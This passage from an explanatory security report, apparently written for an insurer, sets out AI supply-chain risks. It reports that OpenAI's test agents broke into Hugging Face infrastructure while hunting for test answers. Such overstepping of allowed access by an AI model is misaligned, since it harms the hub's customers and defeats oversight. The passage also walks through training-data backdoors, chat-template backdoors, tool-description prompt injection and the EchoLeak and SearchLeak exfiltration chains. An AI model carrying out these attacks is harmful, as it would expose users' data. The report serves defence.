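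| Scanner | Harmless files wrongly flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 0.7% | 1 in 75 |
| ModelScan | 4.2% | 1 in 443 |
| PickleScan | 25.4% | 1 in 2,674 |

The researchers surveyed popular repositories, where Hugging Face had labelled 21 pickle files "unsafe", and classed all 21 as harmless. Popular files are less likely than obscure ones to be malicious, so warnings about them should be wrong more often.

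In the same calculation, 5 of the 989,906 files that pass the scan are malicious, or about 1 in 198,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the scan. This improvement depends on the scanner catching 95% of malicious files. An attacker can download PickleScan or ModelScan and adjust a file until it passes, and the catch rate for such files may be close to zero.

A buyer can act on every alarm more easily than a hub can. Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), and can't delete every file that triggers a warning. The insurer might load ten models a year, so it can treat each alarm as real and pick another model or another copy. This takes an engineer about an hour, and nobody has to decide whether an unfamiliar function is dangerous.

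### A loading procedure for the insurer

The engineer downloads the folder to a separate machine, records its commit hash, and takes these steps before anything reaches the vLLM server:

1. Apply the format rule. The insurer accepts weights only in safetensors or GGUF, and the engineer checks the contents of each file because a name ending in ".safetensors" proves nothing. Pickle files that the model doesn't need, such as saved training settings, get deleted. If a model exists only as a pickle, the engineer looks for another model. Where there is no alternative, the engineer converts it to safetensors on a disposable machine with no network connection, on the assumption that the pickle may run code there.

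2. Scan the folder and read the small files. Any alarm rules the copy out. "Not a pickle", "queued" and an empty result all mean that the scanner has not examined the file, so none of them counts as a pass. The engineer compares the configuration and chat template with those of the original model and asks the assessor about any difference that the publisher hasn't explained. Python files and lists of packages to install need the same review as any other outside software.

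3. Load the model in isolation. The test machine holds no keys or claims data and can't open outgoing connections. It runs the same versions as the live server, started with the same options, or a fault like the missing assertion could stay hidden. The engineer sends every type of request that the claims tool uses, since a template may run only when a request arrives. The model fails if the server starts an unexpected program or tries to reach an outside address. In the Transformers case, the library would have tried to fetch the second repository and the blocked connection would have appeared in the log.

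4. Keep remote code off. `trust_remote_code` stays off and PyTorch's restricted loader stays on, both in the test and on the live server. If a model won't load that way, the insurer chooses a different one. A deadline for a claims project isn't a reason to change the setting.

Malicious code can delay running for days or stay inactive when it detects a test machine, and Pradhan and colleagues found that ModelTracer sometimes missed such variants. The live server therefore still runs under an unprivileged account with outgoing connections blocked, as described earlier. None of these steps checks what behaviour the model learned in training, so a safetensors file can pass them all and still contain a model that someone trained to misbehave. To judge that risk, the insurer needs other evidence, starting with who published the file.

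## Establishing where a model came from and whether it was altered

The insurer's copy of Qwen3-8B could pass every step of the loading procedure and still be the wrong model. The assessor has to answer three questions: whether these are the files the publisher released, whether the publisher is really Alibaba Cloud's Qwen team, and whether the model behaves as described. A vendor who replies that "all our models are signed" has answered at most the first two questions.

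### What each kind of evidence can prove

A hash check is only as reliable as the reference value. If the publisher posts the hash on the same web page as the file, an intruder who can replace one can probably replace the other.

A publisher can add a digital signature to a model file using a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who replaces the file on a model hub can't produce a valid signature for the replacement without the private key. A signed build record covers an earlier stage. The system that produced the file lists the code and inputs it used, then signs the list.

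| Evidence | Are these the released files? | Who is the publisher? | Does the model behave as described? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Yes, if the reference value came by a separate route | No answer | No answer |
| Signature | Yes | Identifies the signer, if the buyer knows which signer to expect | No answer |
| Signed build record | Yes, for the files it lists | Identifies the system that built them | No answer, though it can show which data to investigate |

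### How model signing works

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for model signatures. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers the whole model, including its configuration files. The process has five steps:

1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the result as a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
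2. The program signs the manifest with the private key.
3. The publisher distributes the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The buyer's program checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer.
5. It computes the hashes of the downloaded files again and compares them with the signed ones.

A publisher can sign a model with a company certificate, a bare key or the free signing service Sigstore. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account and the service creates a key during signing, so the publisher has no long-lived key to guard. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that anyone verifying the signature must then supply the signer's claimed identity and the login provider that confirms it.

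An engineer can easily check a model's signature against the wrong identity. An attacker can alter Qwen3-8B and give the altered copy a valid signature under their own email address. If the engineer takes the expected address from the attacker's model page, the altered copy will pass the check. The engineer has to get the signer's identity from another source, such as the publisher's own website, and the insurer should record it in the inventory.

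Maruseac and colleagues credit contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft, Intel and IBM, among others. That is broad support for a standard, but it doesn't show how many published models are signed, so the engineer has to check each model for a signature. If a model has none, the insurer can still vet it and sign its own copy. That signature proves that the live server is loading the model the assessor approved, but not that Alibaba released it.

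The working group also planned to add details such as training data sources to the signed file. These would help a buyer trace a problem, but the publisher's signature would not prove that they are accurate.

### Names that change hands

Hugging Face identifies a model by an account name and a model name. Anyone can open an account, so an attacker can choose an account name that differs from a famous publisher's by one character, or adds a word like "official", and copy the description of the publisher's model. An engineer who follows a link from the publisher's website is less likely to download the impostor's model than one who types the name into a search box.

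A model's name does not guarantee its origin. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that when a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, someone else can register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that request the model by name will then download the replacement.

When a publisher deletes its account, requests for its models normally fail at first, which gives users some warning. Users get no such warning if the publisher moves its models to a new account before deleting the old one, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. If a stranger then registers the old name and recreates the model there, the redirect stops and users get the stranger's model.

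The researchers, who work for the security firm Palo Alto Networks, tried this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered Hugging Face models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each service, they registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access. When they deployed the models through the two catalogues, they got into the machines that ran them. Google had marked such models as verified for deployment, but a customer who relied on that mark would have confirmed only the model's name.

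This was a demonstration, and the researchers removed their code afterwards. In Google's case, they reached only a container with limited access. Google now scans daily for models with missing publishers and blocks their deployment. But the researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim, and they considered the underlying problem unsolved.

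An engineer can prevent the substitution by pinning an exact revision, which means giving the download program a commit hash along with the model's name. If a stranger's new repository doesn't contain that commit, the download fails. If the stranger has copied the original history, the commit still holds the original files, so the download returns the right model.

The server has to load the model using the commit hash recorded in the inventory. If the insurer's start-up script gives vLLM only the model's name, a rebuilt server could fetch the newest version instead. Saraf and Balassiano also advise firms to keep a vetted copy in their own storage, and to search their code for model names in unexpected places such as default settings and comments. For the insurer, loading from its own copy is the simpler rule, and it keeps the claims tool running if the publisher withdraws the model.

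### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

A pinned revision still depends on the hub to deliver the files it stored. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, and they were searching for the test's solutions.

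Hugging Face found that the agents had reached internal datasets, several service credentials and several internal clusters. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) also lists a database and some source-code repositories. In a later account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents had reached five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the test.

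The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean. It had recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, so it had a detailed record to check. But as Dubach points out, the agents may have had enough access to make an unauthorised software release, even though they didn't make one. They were looking for test answers, and an intruder who wanted to alter a popular model might have used similar access to do so.

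The insurer had been relying on Hugging Face for the model, its hashes and the publisher's identity, so a serious enough break-in could compromise all three together. The hashes the engineer computed and stored at the insurer would reveal any later change to the files, but to check a first download, the engineer needs a reference from outside the hub, such as a signature made with a key the hub doesn't hold, or a second copy from the publisher's own site. If the insurer had downloaded a model between 9 and 13 July, when the agents were active, comparing it with such a copy would have been a sensible precaution. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens.

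### Behaviour trained into the weights

A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare string of characters. Otherwise, the model works normally.

A file scan can't find a backdoor trained into a model because the scan looks for code, and the backdoor consists of the same kind of numbers as everything else the model has learned. A signature confirms only that those numbers haven't changed since the publisher signed them, so it can't reveal a backdoor that was already there. The publisher may not know about the backdoor either, since models learn from web pages that anyone can write.

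In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

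Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models impractical to poison. This experiment is good evidence against that assumption, at least for simple behaviour. However, gibberish is probably easy to teach, and the researchers measured it before the models were trained further to become assistants.

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. They trained three sizes of model on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent was supposed to download and run a program from an attacker's site. The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every test request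 and counted a success if at least one try produced the harmful command:

| Parameters | Trigger: a file path containing "anthropic" | Trigger: a rare string placed in the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The clean training had little effect on the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% at the end. The success rate also rose with model size, but three small models are a weak basis for predicting what would happen in much larger ones. The researchers used Qwen3's design but trained the weights themselves, so the results are not evidence of a backdoor in the Qwen3-8B that Alibaba released.

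The attack also took far more than 250 poisoned documents. By the paper's figures, 0.1% of the text is about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent responded to the rare string on 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. The gap between the two studies is smaller in tokens than in documents, because Souly and colleagues used longer documents. Their 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, compared with about 500,000 in the 2,500.

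Ordinary tests didn't reveal the backdoor. After the initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. On test tasks without the trigger, poisoned models produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of tries.

Even an assessor who somehow knew the trigger would need patience. Suppose the backdoor responds on 10.5% of requests, with 32 tries at each, as the rare string did in the largest model. The chance of seeing it at least once in 20 requests is

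1 − (1 − 0.105)²⁰ ≈ 89%.

If each request has a 1.4% chance of success, a 90% chance would take 164 requests, or more than 5,200 tries. An assessor who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it from an unlimited number of possible strings. The odds are a little better if the trigger is ordinary text, because an attacker targeting one firm would choose text that occurs there naturally. The insurer's tests should therefore include its own name, file paths and standard letters. A clean result would still be weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Anyone who sells the insurer a backdoor detector should be able to give its hit rate and false-alarm rate, measured on models the seller didn't poison.

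Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does than to guarantee clean training data. A backdoored agent eventually has to issue the harmful command, which a sandbox, a list of permitted commands or a human approval step can stop. The insurer's claims model only writes text, on a machine that can't reach the internet, so this backdoor would achieve nothing. A backdoor that changed payout figures would get past those controls, and a claims handler would have to catch it by checking the figures against the claim file.

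An attacker can also create a backdoor without training anything. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (2026) describes templates in GGUF files that add a hidden instruction when a trigger appears. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time across 18 models and four inference engines, and Hugging Face's scans missed it. A careful buyer can find this kind of backdoor much more easily than a trained one, because the instruction is in readable text and the loading procedure already includes comparing the template with the original. That comparison is most important for GGUF copies, because someone other than the model's publisher often makes them and the publisher's signature doesn't cover a converted copy.

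### Changes to a model after it is installed

NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026 as a safer way to run AI agents such as OpenClaw. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model*, NemoClaw confines the agent to a sandbox and can run the agent's model on the developer's machine through Ollama. In August, *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) disclosed a flaw in this setup, CVE-2026-65105. NemoClaw made Ollama listen on every network interface without a login, although its installation message gave Ollama's address as localhost. If the developer visited a malicious web page, the page could take control of Ollama.

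The researchers used that control to change the model's chat template, adding their own instruction to every conversation with the agent. The change persisted in later conversations and affected every program that used the model. The model's name and size stayed the same. The sandbox gave no protection because Ollama ran outside it. A hash check on the original download would not have detected the change, because the download had not been tampered with.

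eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that NVIDIA fixed the flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026) gives a severity of 8.1 and shows that the flaw was not on CISA's known-exploited list. The official description mentions only information disclosure and denial of service, and the score's breakdown in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* lists the impact on integrity as "none". That is hard to reconcile with a lasting change to the model. With a high integrity impact and the other answers unchanged, the score would be 8.8.

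The omission could mislead a firm that reads only the official record. The firm would install the update and look for leaked data, but an altered template would remain in place because fixing the vulnerability doesn't restore the model.

The insurer uses vLLM rather than NemoClaw, but an intruder or a careless administrator could change its model too. The model's folder should be read-only for the account that runs vLLM. A nightly job should hash the files on the live server and compare the results with the approved list, which the insurer keeps on another machine so that an intruder can't simply edit both. The job should also compare vLLM's start-up options, since one of them can replace the template without changing the model's files.

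The assessor can also test the running server directly. vLLM reports how many tokens each prompt contained after the template was applied. If a fixed test message has always produced 212 tokens and now produces 260, something has added text to it. A template that adds text only when a trigger appears would pass this test, so the file comparison is still necessary. The assessor can also ask a short set of fixed questions with random sampling switched off and compare the answers with earlier ones, allowing for harmless rounding differences. If the hashes or the token count don't match, the platform engineer should take the server out of use, keep the altered files for investigation and reload the model from the vetted copy.

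## Controlling software packages, build pipelines and plug-ins

The insurer's vetted model still depends on packages that other people keep changing, and a package can run code as freely as a pickle file can. The Python Package Index (PyPI) explains in its *Incident Report* (2026) that most malicious packages are new, often with names that resemble a popular package's. In March 2026, attackers instead put malware into LiteLLM, an existing package that developers install 15 to 20 million times a week.

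### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's free scanner for known software flaws. Many projects run it in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes each new version. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own pipeline in late February and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, which still worked.

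On 19 March the attackers used the access they still had to publish a malicious Trivy release and tamper with two add-ons that run Trivy inside build pipelines. Each version of an add-on has a tag, a label that points to one saved state of the code, and anyone who controls the repository can move it. The attackers moved 76 of the main add-on's 77 tags to malicious code, so pipelines that were set to use a version they had used for years got the malware. It stole credentials before running the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

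LiteLLM's pipeline ran the Trivy scanner without pinning its version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) write in *Security Townhall Updates* that every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which also held the long-lived token for publishing to PyPI. This gave Trivy access to the token, although a scanner does not need to publish anything. Dholakia and Jaff believe the compromised scanner read the token from that environment.

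At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the malware in 1.82.7 was in the gateway's main file and ran when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 added a ".pth" file, which Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if the user never ran LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and login keys, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

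Because of a bug, the ".pth" file launched the malware in a second Python process, which read the same file on starting and launched a third, and so on. An engineer at the AI company FutureSearch had about 11,000 processes on a laptop before forcing it to restart. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the engineer's investigation with the coding assistant Claude Code. The assistant first concluded that the processes were harmless and probably its own. It found the malware about half an hour after the restart, after the engineer pressed it to keep looking. Without the bug, the theft would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

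### How long the versions were available

FutureSearch downloaded a fresh copy of LiteLLM 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58, so the figure of about 40 minutes in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) can't be right. It would mean that PyPI had blocked both versions by 11:19.

PyPI reports that 2 hours 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, which puts the quarantine at about 13:11. Its timeline places the first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, at 11:58, which matches the time FutureSearch recorded writing to PyPI's security team. Because these two independent records agree, two and a half hours is the figure to use. Reports of five hours probably come from LiteLLM's advice that anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 should check their systems. The files had been deleted by 16:00, but PyPI had blocked them almost three hours earlier.

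PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time. This count doesn't measure the number of victims, because a build system may download the same package many times a day and version 1.82.7 did nothing until a program imported the gateway. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching whichever version was newest.

### Why attackers want a gateway package

Firms usually install LiteLLM on machines that hold valuable keys. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when attackers compromised the package again in October, their malware also took model-provider keys from the gateway's database. Such keys are easy to use, and *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the October upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials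 to see which AI models they gave access to.

Many victims in March had installed LiteLLM without choosing it, because it comes with agent frameworks and other AI tools that use it to connect to different models. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* reports that 88% of the packages that depend on LiteLLM were unprotected. An application built on one of these packages could still be safe if its own developers had pinned the LiteLLM version.

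PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from developers' machines and attackers use those tokens to infect more projects. The campaign that compromised LiteLLM also compromised the telnyx package.

### The attacks of May and October

On 11 May, Aikido Security discovered a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, in which attackers had published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript, and two on PyPI, its Python equivalent. One of the two was version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the package that Python programs use to call the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM was not affected because it sends requests to Mistral directly and never installs that package, which shows how having fewer dependencies can reduce risk.

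The October attack on LiteLLM changed the method more by using the project's pipeline, which the March attack had bypassed. Wang traces the break-in to the master key that someone had published by mistake in May. Staff noticed at once and removed the file, but never revoked the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter an internal tool for running AI agents. The tool only needed to propose code changes, but it held a GitHub login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation.

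The attacker used the owner's token to run jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories and collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. They then tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. The change needed an approval they couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to turn off the approval requirement.

A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to publish fixes faster, so that any two engineers could release a version. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang concedes that an attacker with an owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway, though this would have been easier to notice in the logs.

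The pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. PyPI stopped serving it at 13:23. The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads before then. The infected containers stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the staff who could remove them.

The insurer's gateway runs from LiteLLM's official container, which was safe in the March attack because the project had pinned the versions of the packages inside it. In the October attack, the label "latest", which the insurer's inventory lists, pointed to an infected container for more than two and a half hours. If the gateway's machine had downloaded the container again during that time, it would have run the malware.

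### Which controls would have helped

| Control | March attack | October attack |
|---|---|---|
| Locked versions with hashes | Prevents infection, unless the firm updates during the attack | Same |
| Three-day wait before new releases | Prevents infection | Prevents infection |
| Publishing without stored tokens | Removes the token that the attackers stole | No effect |
| Scanners kept away from secrets | Prevents the theft of the token | No effect |
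| Signed build record | Reveals the fake release to anyone who checks | Probably looks valid |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Limits the theft | Limits the theft |

A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package that an application needs, including indirect dependencies, and the installer rejects anything else. In both attacks, the malware arrived under a new version number, so the pinned version was the main protection. If an engineer updated the lock file while the malicious version was available, the hash would not help, because the file would record the malicious package as the approved one. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce a proper lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

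A container's equivalent of a lock file is its digest, a hash of the whole container. The insurer's platform engineer should replace "latest" with the digest of a version the assessor has approved. To test the claims tool's lock file, the assessor changes one character of a hash in a copy of the file and checks that installing from the copy fails.

Waiting a few days before installing new releases takes even less effort. Python's installers can ignore any package uploaded in the last few days, and PyPI uses three days as its example. The March versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours 32 minutes, telnyx for 3 hours 42 minutes and the October release for about 1 hour 43 minutes, so a three-day wait would have covered all of them. Waiting depends on somebody else finding the malware first. If every firm waited, fewer users would stumble on an attack as FutureSearch did, although researchers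 also scan new uploads without installing them for real work. In the telnyx case, reports from trusted researchers triggered the quarantine automatically.

A waiting period also relies on a release's date, so it can miss an attack like the one on Trivy, in which the attackers moved old tags to malicious changes. They copied the original authors, dates and messages onto those changes so that the history looked normal. GitHub even showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions. Aqua Security advises referring to a build add-on by its full commit hash. The insurer will also need an exception to the waiting period for urgent security fixes.

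Only LiteLLM could have applied the next two controls in March. PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature lets a build service prove its identity and receive a token that expires quickly, so there is no permanent token for attackers to steal. LiteLLM adopted it after the attack. Trusted Publishers works best if the scanner runs in a separate environment, because malware in the publishing step could use a short-lived token before it expires. Dholakia and Jaff planned to separate tests, scans and publishing for that reason.

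The insurer doesn't publish packages, but it has a small pipeline that builds the claims tool and installs it on the server. The assessor can add a harmless step alongside the scanner to list the names of the secrets that step can access. If the list includes the server's password or a cloud key, a compromised scanner could take it.

### What a signed build record would have shown

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework from the OpenSSF that grades how far a buyer can trust the record of a build. Level 0 means there is no record. At level 1 a record exists, but whoever made the package could have written anything in it. At level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep the signing key away from the build steps.

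The attackers in March uploaded their files without using LiteLLM's build service, so they could not have produced a level 2 record from it. A firm that refused packages without such a record would have been safe. But LiteLLM had not yet adopted Trusted Publishers, the usual way for a PyPI package to get one, so the firm would probably have had to refuse every earlier version too. Anyone could have made a cruder check by comparing PyPI with GitHub, where neither malicious version had a matching release and the newest tags were for 1.82.6.

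The record would not have helped most buyers in October. The real pipeline made the release, so its signature was genuine. Even level 3 only protects a build from outsiders and other builds, but this attacker could rewrite the build's instructions, as the owner could. A record that named the malicious repository as the source could have exposed the attack, but only to a buyer who knew which repository to expect and checked. Since November LiteLLM has signed its containers without a stored key, but an intruder who controls the pipeline can still get a valid signature.

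### Blocking the way out

Blocking outbound traffic can keep malware from sending out stolen keys, though it doesn't stop the malware from running. The insurer's gateway can't reach the internet, so the malware in the October container could not have sent anything to the attacker's domain. The insurer's build machine and developers' laptops also hold keys, but they have no such restriction yet.

A short list of permitted addresses is harder to enforce on a build machine, because developers need GitHub. If the malware in the Trivy add-ons couldn't reach its own server and found a suitable token, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the stolen data, encrypted, for the attacker to collect. A firewall that allows GitHub wouldn't have blocked the upload. The insurer can reduce the risk by having the build machine fetch packages from an internal copy and giving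 it a GitHub token that can't create repositories.

The March malware could also spread inside a network. FutureSearch found code that would install it on every machine in a Kubernetes cluster, given the necessary access. Blocking the internet connection would not have prevented that.

### Plug-ins and tool servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared format that lets AI assistants use outside tools, such as a calendar or a database, through programs called tool servers. The assistant starts a local tool server with a command from a settings file, and the server runs on the user's machine with the user's privileges. MCP's software kit runs whatever command it receives, according to LiteLLM's summary of an April 2026 advisory by OX Security, so anyone who can edit the settings file can choose what runs.

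The FutureSearch engineer's laptop was infected after the code editor Cursor automatically started one of the company's own tool servers, an old one that hardly anyone used. A helper program called `uvx` then downloaded everything the tool server needed, including a malicious copy of LiteLLM that was six minutes old. The engineer's main project, on the same laptop, was safe because its developers had pinned LiteLLM to a much earlier version, but that restriction didn't apply to the tool server. When the engineer reopened Cursor after the clean-up, it triggered the malicious package again.

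That tool server was a legitimate program with a malicious dependency. In September 2025, the security firm Koi Security reported a tool server that was itself malicious. The npm package, `postmark-mcp`, let assistants send email through the mail service Postmark, which had no involvement in the package. Its first fifteen versions worked as described, but the next added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to the package's author. Blocking unfamiliar network addresses would not have helped, because the copies left through the same mail service as the real messages. A firm that had locked an earlier version would have been safe until it updated, and a reviewer comparing the two versions could have found the new line in minutes.

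A malicious tool server's author can use the AI assistant to steal data. The assistant's model reads each tool's description to decide when to use the tool, so the author can put instructions in the description. This is a form of prompt injection.

FutureSearch now runs its tool server on its own machines. Users connect to it over the internet, so a poisoned package can no longer read files on their laptops. They instead have to trust the operator, who sees everything the assistant sends and can change the server without users installing an update.

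The insurer should also apply this scrutiny to its plug-in for the contract archive, and whoever becomes the plug-in's owner should approve each new version before staff get it. Developers need the same approval for tool servers they connect to their coding assistants. They should specify the server's exact version in the settings file and use a lock file to fix the versions of its packages.

### Package names that a model made up

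Coding models sometimes suggest installing a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who learns which nonexistent names a model tends to generate can register a package under one of them. A developer who follows the suggestion then installs the attacker's package, and because the installation succeeds, the suggestion looks correct.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models name software packages that don't exist. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, and checked every package the models named against the public indexes. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers also repeated prompts that had led to an invented name, ten times each, and in 43% of cases the same name came back every time. An attacker can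 therefore find names worth registering by asking the model ordinary questions.

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave. A newer assistant that looks up a package before recommending it should make fewer of these mistakes. But the lookup doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then exists. PyPI gets 700 to 800 new projects a day, too many for its staff to examine each one closely.

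A waiting period protects less here than it did against the LiteLLM attacks. Malware in a popular package reaches thousands of machines in minutes, so somebody notices. A package under an invented name might get only a few downloads a week and be months old when the insurer's developer installs it. A lock file doesn't help, because the developer is adding the package for the first time.

The insurer can instead let its developers and their coding assistants install only from an internal index of approved packages. When someone asks to add a package, a second developer checks whether the project's own page links to it, how long people have used it, and whether the claims tool needs it. The assessor can test the rule by asking a coding assistant to install a harmless, unapproved public package. If the installation succeeds, the assistant is still using the public index.

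## Tracing how a copilot can be made to leak data

The insurer learns about most flaws in its office copilot from outside researchers. Their disclosures tend to have a dramatic name and a long chain of technical steps. The assessor can make sense of almost any of them by answering five questions:

1. How did the attacker's text reach the model?
2. What did the user have to do?
3. What data could the assistant reach?
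4. How did the data get out?
5. Which defences should have stopped the leak, and why did they fail?

Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". A leak needs all three, so removing any one of them prevents it. What the user has to do for the attack to work affects how many people it could succeed against. The assessor can use the defences that failed to decide what to ask the vendor.

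Suppose an attacker has sent the claims manager an email about late invoices that contains instructions for the copilot. The copilot would retrieve the email when she asked her question about late invoices. It could reach her mail, chats and files, as well as every contract the firm has, through the archive plug-in's account. The data might leave in the web address of a picture when her browser fetched it. The insurer depends largely on the vendor to prevent that, but it can restrict the plug-in's account now.

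### EchoLeak

Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in January 2025, and it became public in June. The attack started with an email that anyone could send to an employee of the target company. The employee didn't have to open it, because Copilot could retrieve it along with internal documents when the employee later asked a question.

An attacker can't choose the employee's question, so the email has to match many possible ones. Aim Labs assumed that Copilot's search splits long texts into pieces and looks for those closest in meaning to the question. It therefore wrote a long email with sections on common office subjects, such as staff leave, and repeated its instructions in each. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. This shows that the attack could work, but Aim Labs doesn't give a success rate.

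The instructions told the model to pick the most sensitive information it had and add it to the address of an image. The model could only pick from what was already in the conversation, including earlier messages and the files Copilot had retrieved, so a salary file it had not retrieved could not be leaked this way.

Microsoft had four defences against this, and all of them failed:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
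- Copilot removed links and images that pointed outside the organisation, but it did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
- The web page had a content security policy, which lists the addresses from which a browser may load images. The attacker's site was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was. That service would fetch any address it received, so it passed the data on to the attacker.
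- Copilot normally names its sources. The email told its "recipient" never to refer to it, and Copilot left it out.

Microsoft could fix the faults in link removal and the Teams service much as it would fix any web flaw. The classifier is harder to repair because normal emails also ask their readers to do things. According to Aim Labs, no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack.

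### SearchLeak

A year later, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described an attack on the same product that began with a link. Researchers at the security firm Varonis exploited Copilot's search page, which accepted a search phrase as part of its web address. Copilot treated the phrase as a prompt, so an attacker could put instructions in a link and Copilot would follow them with the permissions of whoever clicked it. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so filters that look for suspicious addresses were unlikely to block it.

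The instructions could make Copilot search the victim's mail, calendar and files, so the attacker could get data that wasn't already in the conversation. In the demonstration, the attacker stole the subject line of one email, which would be enough to break into an account if it contained a login code.

Copilot marked its answers as plain text to stop the browser from loading images in them, but only after it had finished each answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before Copilot applied the marking. The image's address belonged to Bing, which the page's content security policy allowed. Bing's image search then fetched a second address, which was on the attacker's server and contained the stolen title.

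Bing was already on the list of permitted addresses that Aim Labs published with EchoLeak. Aim Labs used Teams, but anyone who read the list could have checked it for other services that fetch addresses on request, which is the kind of review Taler recommends. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published it on 15 June.

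### CoSnitch

Varonis had also found one-click flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) covers the first. *CoSnitch* (Varonis, 2026) covers the second, CVE-2026-24301, which is more serious because its effects can last.

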